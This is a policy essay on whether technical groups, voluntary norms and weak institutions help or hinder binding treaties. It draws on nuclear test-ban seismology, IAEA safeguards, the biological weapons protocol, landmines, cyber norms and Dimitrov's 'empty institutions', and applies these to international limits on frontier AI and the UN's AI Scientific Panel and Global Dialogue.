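| Ozone | November 2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2030 |
| Median of the five frameworks | Around the end of 2029 | Autumn 2035 | Mid-2032 | Spring 2038 |

The first of these dates has already passed without a protocol. If the AI Futures Project is right, a new framework would probably produce its first binding limit too late, even at the pace of the ozone agreements. The group's forecasts are uncertain, and it had shortened them sharply that month. But a slow sequence would produce limits in time only if AI developed several years later than the group expects, or if governments moved much faster than they did on ozone.

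Governments can move faster when they want to. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl took effect six months after the explosion. Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before ratification, or adopt a framework and its first protocol together, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for AI. An adjustment procedure like Montreal's would help keep a limit up to date, but at METR's rate the time horizon would triple in the six months before an adjustment became binding. Governments might therefore have to let a technical body revise the limit under rules fixed in advance. That would require them to give up more control at the start than any of these frameworks did.

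## What came before binding arms control

A country can lose a war because of a neighbour's secret weapons programme, which is a more serious harm than losing fish to a neighbour's pollution. Governments therefore want more proof before signing an arms control treaty than before signing an environmental one, and they are less willing to allow foreign inspections. The ozone and acid rain agreements may be poor guides to frontier AI for this reason. Weapons treaties have their own history of technical and voluntary work, and the longest example is nuclear testing.

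### The experts of 1958

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with far more force than its designers expected. Fallout contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were both discussing a ban. President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political matter, but then agreed to the meeting.

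*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the Soviet government thought the experts at the meeting would fill in the details of a treaty that was already coming, while the American government thought they would find out whether a treaty was feasible at all.

The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder to detect because their only sign at a distance was seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one contained underground test, a small American one in Nevada. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. A British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which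 would do the same for events as large as a five-kiloton explosion, won general support.

Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10% of those events, which meant between 20 and 100 visits a year. The West wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts left that question to the diplomats, who never settled it.

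The technical agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from new tests, which suggested that the agreed system could identify explosions only above 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Another American scientist, Albert Latter, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban, that American weapons scientists designed such studies of evasion to undermine Eisenhower's initiative.

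If a state hides one test among *n* unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose *k* of the tremors at random, they visit the right site with probability *k*/*n*. In the earlier example of two rivals, honest restraint became the better choice once the chance of catching a cheat passed one third. By early 1963, Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year, and President Kennedy wanted eight to ten.

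| Unexplained tremors a year | Chance with 3 inspections | Chance with 8 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 8% |
| 12 | 25% | 67% |
| 8 | 38% | 100% |

With 100 tremors, the low end of Romney's estimate, neither Kennedy's nor Khrushchev's proposed number of inspections was close to enough. With 12, only Kennedy's was enough, but with 8, Khrushchev's was too. Better seismology could therefore have made the number of inspections Moscow would tolerate acceptable to Washington, which is how incrementalists expect technical work to help.

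Seismology improved. By 1962 American officials had already cut their estimate of unexplained events in the Soviet Union to 10 to 15 a year, though this estimate was for larger explosions than Romney's. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva posts. If measurement had been the main obstacle, a full ban should have followed within a few years, but it took until 1996.

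A limit stated in a shared unit also turned out to be unequal. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the figure. American experts related magnitude *m* to explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, by *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, so 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. Later work estimated that 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock transmitted explosive energy more efficiently. American weapons designers could therefore have tested bombs four times as large as their Soviet counterparts could. A threshold in training compute could have a similar flaw if one country's developers got much more capability from each operation.

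### Whether the partial ban displaced the full one

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into trying again to agree on a nuclear test ban. They still could not agree on inspections. According to the IAEA, 34 US senators proposed a resolution in May 1963 urging a partial ban. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a full ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could watch for these tests with its own instruments, so the treaty had no inspectors and no international monitoring. It entered into force in October 1963, about two months after they signed it.

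People who fear crowding out have good evidence here. The public had mostly protested against fallout, and the treaty removed most of it. Johnson writes that much of the drive for a full ban disappeared once testing had gone underground. Ratification also worked against a full ban, because the US Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only if the government kept up an extensive programme of underground tests, and Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales write that the effort to agree on inspections and on monitoring stations inside each country was "effectively postponed for a generation".

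It is harder to show that the partial ban displaced a full one that governments would otherwise have signed. Kennedy's negotiators tried for a full ban in Moscow in July 1963 and gave up within days. Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, a full ban would have had too little support in the Senate to be ratified. Without the partial ban, there would probably have been no treaty in 1963 and more fallout. The American weapons laboratories and the military opposed the next serious attempt, from 1977 to 1980, and the election of Margaret Thatcher in Britain and the hostage crisis in Iran also set it back. More public pressure might have helped President Carter against the laboratories, but the partial ban had eased the worry about fallout that used to produce such pressure. The partial ban may therefore have hurt the chances of a full ban about 15 years later.

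The partial ban was a binding treaty that made governments stop something, so it does not show that a voluntary standard would have had the same effect. Its effect probably came from dealing with the part of the problem that voters could see.

Two smaller agreements divided opinion in the same way. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, which hardly restricted them. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal called the agreement a "disgraceful conspiracy" that blocked a full ban. A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals, and under it the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of the larger ones. No explosion triggered an inspection, but a Soviet negotiator, Roland Timerbaev, thought the talks may have contributed to later verification.

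### Twenty years of shared seismology

In 1973 another meeting of seismologists in Geneva achieved little. Console (2025), another participant, recalls in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system and that experts needed a standing group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Non-nuclear and non-aligned states had pressed for it, partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests.

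American, Soviet, British and Indian scientists took part in the group's early work, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. In 1978 the group settled on a design with a network of more than 50 stations, a way to exchange data, and international centres to process it. The group then tested the design on ordinary earthquakes.

| Global test | Participation | What the stations sent |
|---|---|---|
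| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Measurements that analysts read off the recordings, such as arrival times |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Whole recordings as well, to four data centres |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous data from the primary stations, to one centre |

In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013), who chaired the group from 1983, gives several reasons for its success. Governments gave it long mandates, and it had only two chairmen in 20 years, whereas international bodies usually rotate the post. Its official standing made governments willing to pay for stations and tests as well as send people to meetings. It kept working through the worst years of the late Cold War. In 1984, a few months after Soviet intelligence had mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack,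 the experts unanimously adopted their *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament*.

The group's work influenced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations and follows the 1978 design. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist and member of the group since 1976, coordinated the talks on monitoring, and the group's data centre gave its software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The seismic work also served as a model for the treaty's other networks, which detect underwater explosions, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Johnson calls this the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiations.

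Governments still disagreed about the design, including how much the data centre should interpret its results. The United States wanted little interpretation. Most other governments objected that they could not analyse so much data themselves and would have to trust the few that could, so in May 1996 negotiators agreed that the centre would filter the data and help members use it. When nuclear powers made the political decision to accept a ban on explosions of any size, they also changed what the network had to detect. Russia then asked for extra stations near the test sites, because a network designed to detect one-kiloton explosions might miss smaller ones.

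The talks on inspections were different, even though the negotiators were often the same people. The experts agreed fairly easily on what inspectors should look for. They could not settle who could request an inspection, whether an accuser could use its own intelligence, or how many votes an inspection would need. China wanted inspections to be a last resort, Israel worried about its nuclear site at Dimona, and the United States wanted quick access. The negotiators eventually required approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of a council, a political choice that seismology could not have settled.

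The seismologists did not persuade governments to negotiate either. Dahlman writes that their work was neither a substitute for political talks nor a commitment to begin them. They had been working for more than 17 years when formal negotiations began in January 1994. Johnson credits the negotiations to the end of the Cold War, campaigns by citizens, pauses in testing by Russia, France and the United States, and a 1995 deadline for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to decide whether to extend it, which let countries without nuclear weapons demand a test ban in return. The Soviet pause owed a lot to a protest movement in Kazakhstan, where people feared contamination from the main test site. In the United States, Congress imposed the pause on President George H. W. Bush, who wanted to continue testing.

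All this fits the view that politics decides when a treaty comes, but the opportunity was brief. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. If the negotiators had needed 20 more months to design and test a monitoring system, they would not have finished before India's tests. The group's last global test alone took five years. The prepared design did not persuade governments to negotiate, but without it there might not have been a treaty.

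### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The Geneva conference negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty could adopt a text only by consensus, which India blocked in August 1996. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. President Clinton signed it two weeks later. The treaty had still not taken effect by September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published that month.

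The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states to enter into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Other states continue to join. Tonga's ratification completed the treaty's membership in the Pacific region, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, but Tonga is not one of the 44.

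Most of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. When North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, the network was only about 60% complete. More than 20 stations still recorded the test, although it was smaller than the one-kiloton explosions the network was designed to detect. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, some 7,000 kilometres away, picked up a radioactive gas that confirmed the test. Inspectors could have resolved most of the remaining doubts, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it enters into force.

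Governments have mostly behaved as if the nuclear test ban treaty were in force. North Korea is the only state known to have tested since 1998, and IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes all the signatories as compliant. That restraint is now less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

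A good seismic network cannot settle such an accusation if the alleged test was too small to detect. The governments arguing over the seismic evidence also never fully knew how strong it was. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, after the Cold War researchers compared the official lists of tests with the records of NORSAR, a Norwegian array that the United States financed, and found that it had recorded every American and Soviet test.

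### Safeguards before the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear safeguards are the best case for incrementalists. The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, let the agency check that nuclear material was not used in weapons if the agency had supplied the material or a government had asked it to monitor it. A country that wanted no help and made no such request did not have to accept safeguards. The agency wrote its first safeguards rules in 1961 for small reactors, then extended them to large reactors and later to plants that process fuel.

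The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this optional service into a duty. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency then worked out a standard agreement, under which inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. Its books should show 510. If inspectors measure 504, 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. A measurement error of about 1% could explain that gap, but the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved any material.

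Without an agency that had already done this work, the drafters would have had to create one or leave compliance with the treaty unchecked. But the superpowers wanted the treaty for other reasons. Johnson traces their interest to the Cuban missile crisis and their fear of a world with many nuclear states, and writes that the text mainly reflected their interests. Existing institutions also delayed agreement on safeguards. When Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts in August 1967, they left the safeguards article blank because members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, already had their own inspectors and did not want to replace them. The treaty also demanded relatively little of the countries that wrote it, since the safeguards applied to everyone else.

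After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency regularly visited. The accounts for declared material had given little warning. The agency first tightened what it could under its existing powers, then in 1997 approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more and gives inspectors access to more places. More than 140 states have brought one into force. However, each state decides whether to accept a protocol. Iran signed one in 2003, applied it for a time without ratifying it, and then stopped.

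States tightened an early standard that had proved too weak, which is almost the opposite of baseline lock-in. But they did so only after a scandal, and the states that worried inspectors most could refuse the tighter standard.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1986, members were supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but the declarations were not legally binding, and for decades fewer than half the members submitted them.

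In 1991 members asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures scientifically. The experts studied 21 measures and reported in 1993 that some combinations could be useful. The next year a special conference assigned a new group to draft a binding protocol, with the United States, Russia and China all taking part. By 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits and investigations.

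That July the United States rejected the protocol. American officials argued that it would not detect determined cheating and would expose secrets from drug companies and defence laboratories. Tóth, who had led the technical preparations that collapsed, later led successful ones as head of the organisation that operates the test-ban network.

Incrementalists would have expected a better outcome, because rival powers had shared the technical work, governments had asked for a treaty, and a draft was ready. One explanation is that the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms control treaties generally. Another is that the American objection was partly right. A laboratory can grow a weapon from a tiny sample in the same tanks it uses for vaccines, then clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. Experts worked on that problem for ten years without solving it. Frontier AI poses some of the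 same difficulty because anyone who has a model can copy it, although training one still takes a data centre that satellites can see.

Technical objections are not always sincere, however. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors under the future Chemical Weapons Convention could go anywhere at any time. After Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle, the United States retreated, proposing a much weaker procedure in 1991. Johnson reports that some observers think the original demand was a pose that nobody expected Moscow to accept, while others point out that American intelligence agencies and chemical companies became more involved once a treaty looked possible. Under either explanation, a lack of technical knowledge about inspections was not the obstacle in 1984.

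### A weak landmine protocol and a ban outside it

A protocol to the 1980 UN convention on cruel or indiscriminate weapons restricted how armies could use landmines but did not ban them. It didn't cover civil wars, where mines were killing and maiming many civilians. Governments strengthened it in May 1996 by extending it to civil wars and requiring many mines to disarm themselves after a time, but they allowed up to nine years to comply. The talks ran by consensus, so the rules could go only as far as the least willing states would accept.

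Disappointed campaigners and several governments pursued a ban on anti-personnel landmines elsewhere. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and they rejected American requests for exceptions, including one for Korea. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

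The revised protocol was weak, but it seems to have helped bring about the ban by showing campaigners and sympathetic governments that they had nothing more to hope for from the UN talks. This suggests that a weak standard doesn't reliably reassure governments enough to prevent a stronger rule. The protocol also gave the Ottawa treaty its definition of an anti-personnel mine, almost word for word. The treaty dropped only the word "primarily", which would have let armies keep mines that they said had another main purpose.

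The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the mine ban, though it could save many lives without them. In 2025 all three Baltic states, Finland and Poland, which border Russia, announced that they were leaving. A ban on frontier AI that only willing states joined would be weaker still, because a few states have nearly all of the most capable models. Without the United States and China, it would leave most of the danger in place.

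### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

States have worked on rules for cyber operations for more than two decades without producing a binding limit. Groups of government experts, with Russian, Chinese and American members, met at the UN from 2004. In 2015 one of these groups agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

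Russia has long asked for a treaty on information security. The United States and its allies have replied that international law already applies and that states should carry out the agreed norms before they write new ones. This reply is one sign that the norms crowded out a treaty. But Western governments distrusted the Russian proposals before the norms existed, partly because they suspected that Moscow wanted to control what people could read online. The norms gave them a convenient new argument against a treaty they already opposed.

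Inspectors would also have little to count under a cyber treaty. A seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion in another country, but nobody can count stored attack code from outside, and a state can deny that hackers work for it. In 2025 UN members agreed to make their discussions on cybersecurity permanent, but the norms for state behavior remain voluntary.

### What separates the cases

| Technical or voluntary work | Did rivals take part? | Was a treaty mandate in view? | Did the leading powers want the limit once a text was ready? | Result |
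|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring, 1976–96 | Yes | A ban was an official goal; the mandate came in 1994 | In 1996 they did, though not firmly enough to ratify | A treaty that is not in force and a network that works |
| Nuclear safeguards, 1957–68 | Yes, after early Soviet opposition | From about 1965 | Yes | A binding duty on non-nuclear states |
| Biological verification, 1992–2001 | Yes | From 1994 | The United States did not | No protocol |
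| Mine protocol, 1980–96 | Yes | Not for a ban | No | A ban without the largest powers |
| Cyber norms, 2004–25 | Yes | No | They disagreed | No treaty |

Rivals took part in the technical work in every case, so their participation cannot explain why only some succeeded, though it may still be necessary. When a limit had to be checked inside a rival's territory, negotiators had a workable method only after the rivals' experts had argued over it. The 1963 test ban did not need joint work because each side could monitor compliance from its own territory.

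The experts' mandate explains more of the outcome. Most of the governments involved said they wanted a nuclear test ban, and they asked the seismologists to specify a system to monitor it. The group therefore knew what it had to detect and could check whether it had succeeded. Experts on cyber norms had no such limit to design for. The biological weapons case shows that even a formal mandate can fail if a leading power changes its mind or if the activity is too hard to observe.

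In the early work, seismologists measured explosions and the IAEA measured nuclear material, the same things the treaties later restricted. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is used to check whether a company follows its own procedures, so the negotiators of a later treaty could reuse little of it beyond the vocabulary. Shared tests of dangerous capabilities would come closer to measuring what a treaty might restrict.

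The table has only five cases, and technical groups that led to no binding agreement are as easy to overlook as failed framework conventions, so it probably makes technical work look more productive than it is.

The nearest equivalent to the GSE for frontier AI would be a standing group of American, Chinese and other experts assigned to work out how states could verify a limit on dangerous models. Governments could set one up while refusing to negotiate the limit itself, as they did with the GSE in 1976. Its members would need access to real data centres and models for their trials. The seismologists needed less access because they could practise on earthquakes without anyone revealing secrets.

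## Whether institutions are built to prevent treaties

After negotiations on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, the convention's members agreed to meet every year on subjects such as laboratory security, but gave these meetings no power to negotiate. Governments often create a similar institution when a negotiation fails. It may keep governments discussing the subject until a treaty becomes possible, but it may also help those that never wanted a treaty, because they can point to it when somebody asks for one. Dimitrov (2020) argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* that governments sometimes create institutions partly for this purpose.

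### Ten years among the negotiators

Dimitrov spent ten years as a participant observer at environmental talks, attended 21 rounds of negotiations, and interviewed 44 diplomats and policymakers. Official records seldom show why a government supported a weak body, because no delegation announces in a plenary session that it hopes to prevent a treaty. Some delegates will admit this aim in an informal conversation or a confidential interview.

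Dimitrov studies the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and argues that governments deliberately left them without the means to make or carry out policy. By contrast, many institutions disappoint because they run out of money or their members ignore them.

Diplomats can be wrong about each other's motives, or blame a rival for an outcome they also preferred. Dimitrov was also close to the EU in the climate talks. Andrée and Katz-Rosene (2021) mention his formal role on its delegation since 2009 in their podcast interview with him, *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*. The EU usually wanted more from these talks than most large emitters did, so its delegates had some reason to see a weak result as sabotage.

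A bigger problem is that all three cases are disappointments, so they can show how an empty institution blocks policy but not how often this happens. The seismologists who began meeting in Geneva in 1976 would have counted as an empty institution because they had no power to negotiate a test ban, but the 1996 treaty used their design for a seismic monitoring network.

### The UN Forum on Forests

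Governments had been arguing about a forest convention for about ten years when they created the UN Forum on Forests in 2000. Canada and several European countries wanted a treaty, while the United States, Brazil and others did not. Two temporary UN bodies had discussed forests since 1995 and produced about 270 proposals for action, but did not settle whether to negotiate a treaty. The United States then proposed the forum.

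Dimitrov found that treaty supporters helped to strip the forum of powers. A forum that worked fairly well would have made a treaty look unnecessary, and they hoped a useless one would fail and prove that the world needed a treaty.

By choosing a useless forum, the treaty's supporters gambled that its failure would make a treaty more likely. Suppose they valued a treaty at 10, a fairly useful forum at 4 and a useless one at 0. If a useful forum left a 10% chance of a treaty, it was worth 4.6 on average (a tenth of 10 plus nine tenths of 4). A useless forum was the better choice only if its failure would raise the chance of a treaty above 46%. No treaty followed, so they were left with only the useless forum.

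Diplomats later used the forum's mandate to turn away policy proposals, since they could answer that the forum had no authority to make policy. In the podcast interview, Dimitrov describes governments using such a body as an excuse to say, "We don't need anything else". *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005), an earlier paper on the forum, describes some institutions as decoys that governments design to pre-empt governance.

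The forum's founding resolution was slightly more open than this suggests. It listed "policy development" among the forum's functions, and members were to consider within five years what a mandate for a legal framework might contain. They missed that deadline and in 2007 adopted a non-binding instrument on forests instead. In 2017 they agreed on a plan to increase the world's forest area by 3% by 2030. The forum therefore produced some policy, though none that governments had to follow, so it might be fairer to call it very weak than empty.

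### The Commission on Sustainable Development

Governments set up the commission in 1992 to follow up the Rio summit. Its 53 members met in New York, reviewed progress on subjects from drinking water to transport, and issued nonbinding recommendations. In 2007 and 2011 they could not even agree on recommendations. The UN replaced the commission in 2013 with another forum for discussion.

The commission fits the description of an empty institution better than a decoy. It covered too many subjects to substitute for any particular treaty, and governments kept making binding environmental treaties elsewhere. In 2001, for example, they agreed to ban or restrict a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals. The commission may have weakened demand for treaties in general, but not enough to prevent that one.

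### The Copenhagen Accord

In December 2009, 119 heads of state and government came to Copenhagen, where many people expected a new climate treaty. When the talks failed, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Adoption required consensus, and Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, so the conference only "took note" of the Accord.

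Dimitrov credits this rejection with keeping the climate talks going. If the conference had adopted the Accord, leaders could have presented it as the new global agreement and stopped negotiating. Because the Accord had no official standing, the UN still had to produce a treaty.

But much of the rejected text reappeared in the Paris Agreement and the decisions that came with it.

| | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Paris conference, 2015 |
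|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Warming below 2°C | Well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C |
| National action | Each country chose its own pledge | Each country chooses its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years |
| Money for developing countries | $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same goal until 2025, then a higher one |
| Checking | National reports, with international consultation | A common system of reporting and review |

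On this reading, the Copenhagen Accord was an early version of the Paris Agreement. Someone who thinks the Paris Agreement requires too little could still consider the Accord harmful, because it established the idea that countries choose their own targets.

Events in Cancún a year later help to separate the two readings. After the chair overruled Bolivia, governments formally adopted the Accord's main elements, along with a new climate fund and other institutions. In the podcast interview, Dimitrov calls these decisions "very substantive". The talks continued and led to Paris, so adopting the Accord's contents did not end the search for a treaty. Adopting them in Copenhagen, with 119 leaders eager to announce a success, might have been more damaging, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that governments later adopted the Accord's main elements.

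### Three explanations for an empty institution

Dimitrov offers three hypotheses about why governments create such institutions. One is that governments follow a norm of environmental multilateralism, under which they should keep working together on a shared problem even after talks fail. This norm would explain why nearly every country joined the forest forum, including those that wanted nothing from it.

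The annual meetings on biological weapons suggest that something similar happens outside environmental politics. The United States had rejected the protocol and was reluctant to hold regular meetings, while other members wanted to save what they could. The meetings were therefore weak because their supporters had little bargaining power, not because an opponent had designed them as a decoy. But the norm doesn't explain why governments keep some failed talks going and abandon others.

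The hypothesis that governments want to hide a failure fits Copenhagen best, because presidents and prime ministers had travelled there in front of the world's press and needed something to announce. It fits the forest forum less well, because few voters were following forest diplomacy in 2000. If hiding failure is the main motive, empty institutions should appear mostly after well-publicised talks, and governments should lose interest in them once press coverage ends.

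The strongest claim is the decoy hypothesis, that an empty institution neutralises pressure and so makes a treaty less likely. The forest forum is the best evidence for it, since an opponent of the treaty proposed the forum and diplomats later used its mandate against new policies. However, the forest talks had deadlocked before the forum existed, so its emptiness may have resulted from the disagreement that was already preventing a treaty.

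There was also less pressure for a forest treaty than the hypothesis suggests. In 1997 dozens of environmental groups signed a declaration against a forest convention because they expected it to be weak and to serve the timber trade. Many campaigners had already turned to private schemes that certify wood from well-managed forests. Dimitrov also points out in the interview that governments have less need for a treaty when a problem mostly stays within borders. Apart from the loss of species and the effect on the climate, most of the damage from felling a forest falls on the country that fells it. That alone could explain why there is no forest treaty.

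Consensus can also produce an empty institution without anyone planning one. Any member can remove the part it dislikes, and if several do so, there may be nothing left but an annual meeting. Dimitrov recalls a 2007 session of the UN's climate science panel at which Saudi Arabia objected to a map of how warming would affect water supplies. The other delegations were furious, but after a day and a half of separate talks, they left the map out because of that single objection.

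The forum could still have done harm after the deadlock. For example, if US policy or public concern had changed in 2005, opponents of a treaty could have answered that the forum needed more time. To test this, a researcher would need to find a time when enough governments were ready for a forest treaty but the forum's existence held them back. Dimitrov shows that diplomats used the mandate to resist policy proposals, but this evidence of obstruction does not show that a treaty would otherwise have followed.

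*Participation and cooperation in global climate governance* (Rowan 2019) statistically estimates what governments wanted from their choices to join more than 60 climate institutions that governments had created outside the main UN process. Those frustrated by slow progress joined institutions that build skills and support ambitious action. Those worried about costly duties joined institutions that focus on negotiation, and used them to undermine effective cooperation. Membership was also associated with the ambition of countries' Paris targets. This doesn't prove that the institutions lowered the targets, because reluctant governments would probably have chosen weak ones anyway. But it suggests that dissatisfied governments use additional forums to slow progress, and that it is worth asking who wanted a forum to be created.

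### A short test for decoys

The forest case suggests three questions to ask of a new body:

- Did opponents of binding rules propose it?
- Does its mandate forbid it to make or carry out policy?
- Do governments cite it as a reason to reject stronger proposals?

A weak mandate alone is poor evidence that an institution was built to prevent a treaty. Suppose 15 deadlocked negotiations each produce an equally powerless body. Treaty opponents wanted 5 of these bodies in order to block an agreement, while governments created the other 10 to save face or to keep talking. Only a third of the bodies were then built to prevent a treaty.

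Now suppose opponents proposed 4 of the 5 decoys but only 2 of the 10 other bodies. Two thirds of those 6 bodies are decoys. If governments later cite all 4 of those decoys to block proposals, but only 1 of the other 2 bodies, then 4 of the 5 bodies that meet all three conditions are decoys. The proportions are invented, but they illustrate why the questions identify decoys better when asked together.

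The forest forum meets all three conditions, but this proves little because the conditions were drawn from its history. The group of seismologists in Geneva is a fairer check. Supporters of a nuclear test ban had pressed for the group, so applying the conditions in 1976 would have correctly shown that it was not built to prevent a treaty. A critic who looked only at its mandate might have dismissed it.

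Knowing who proposed a body mostly helps establish its original purpose. Its effect depends more on whether governments cite it to block treaty proposals. This should be checked again as the body ages, because governments can use a body that treaty supporters created in good faith as an excuse ten years later.

### Who proposed the UN's two AI bodies

The UN now has two bodies that resemble those in Dimitrov's study. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society.

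In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) trace the UN's AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue to a report by experts who advised Secretary-General António Guterres. Their organisation, which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights, had suggested a panel to those experts. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, governments agreed to create both bodies in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology. They then spent several months in New York negotiating the details.

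The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* describes it as an American resolution with 123 co-sponsors. This is probably a mix-up with a separate AI resolution that the US ambassador introduced in March 2024 (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

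In the speeches that day, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, governments did not seem to be trying to prevent a treaty. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, wanted help building AI skills and a real part in making the rules. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

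The Assembly later appointed the Panel's 40 members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes this as the launch of the first global scientific body of its kind. The United States, the government most openly opposed to international rules on AI, didn't want even the Panel and voted against the appointments. In the forest case, by contrast, it had proposed the body that took the place of a treaty.

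### What the founding resolution leaves out

The mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue are much closer to the forest forum's. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and does not adopt decisions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion. The subjects include the safety of AI systems and the compatibility of different countries' rules, so the official agenda includes trade-style convergence but not binding limits.

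Neither body may deal with military AI, and governments tightened this exclusion during the negotiations. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The third draft stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, dated 17 July, limited both bodies' activities to the non-military domain, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The drafts do not identify which governments asked for the change.

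The exclusion of military technology from the Dialogue's mandate could matter a lot for frontier AI, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both companies and armies. A government that disliked a proposed limit on such models could object that the limit concerned military technology and so fell outside the mandate. Diplomats negotiating over forests rejected proposals with much the same argument.

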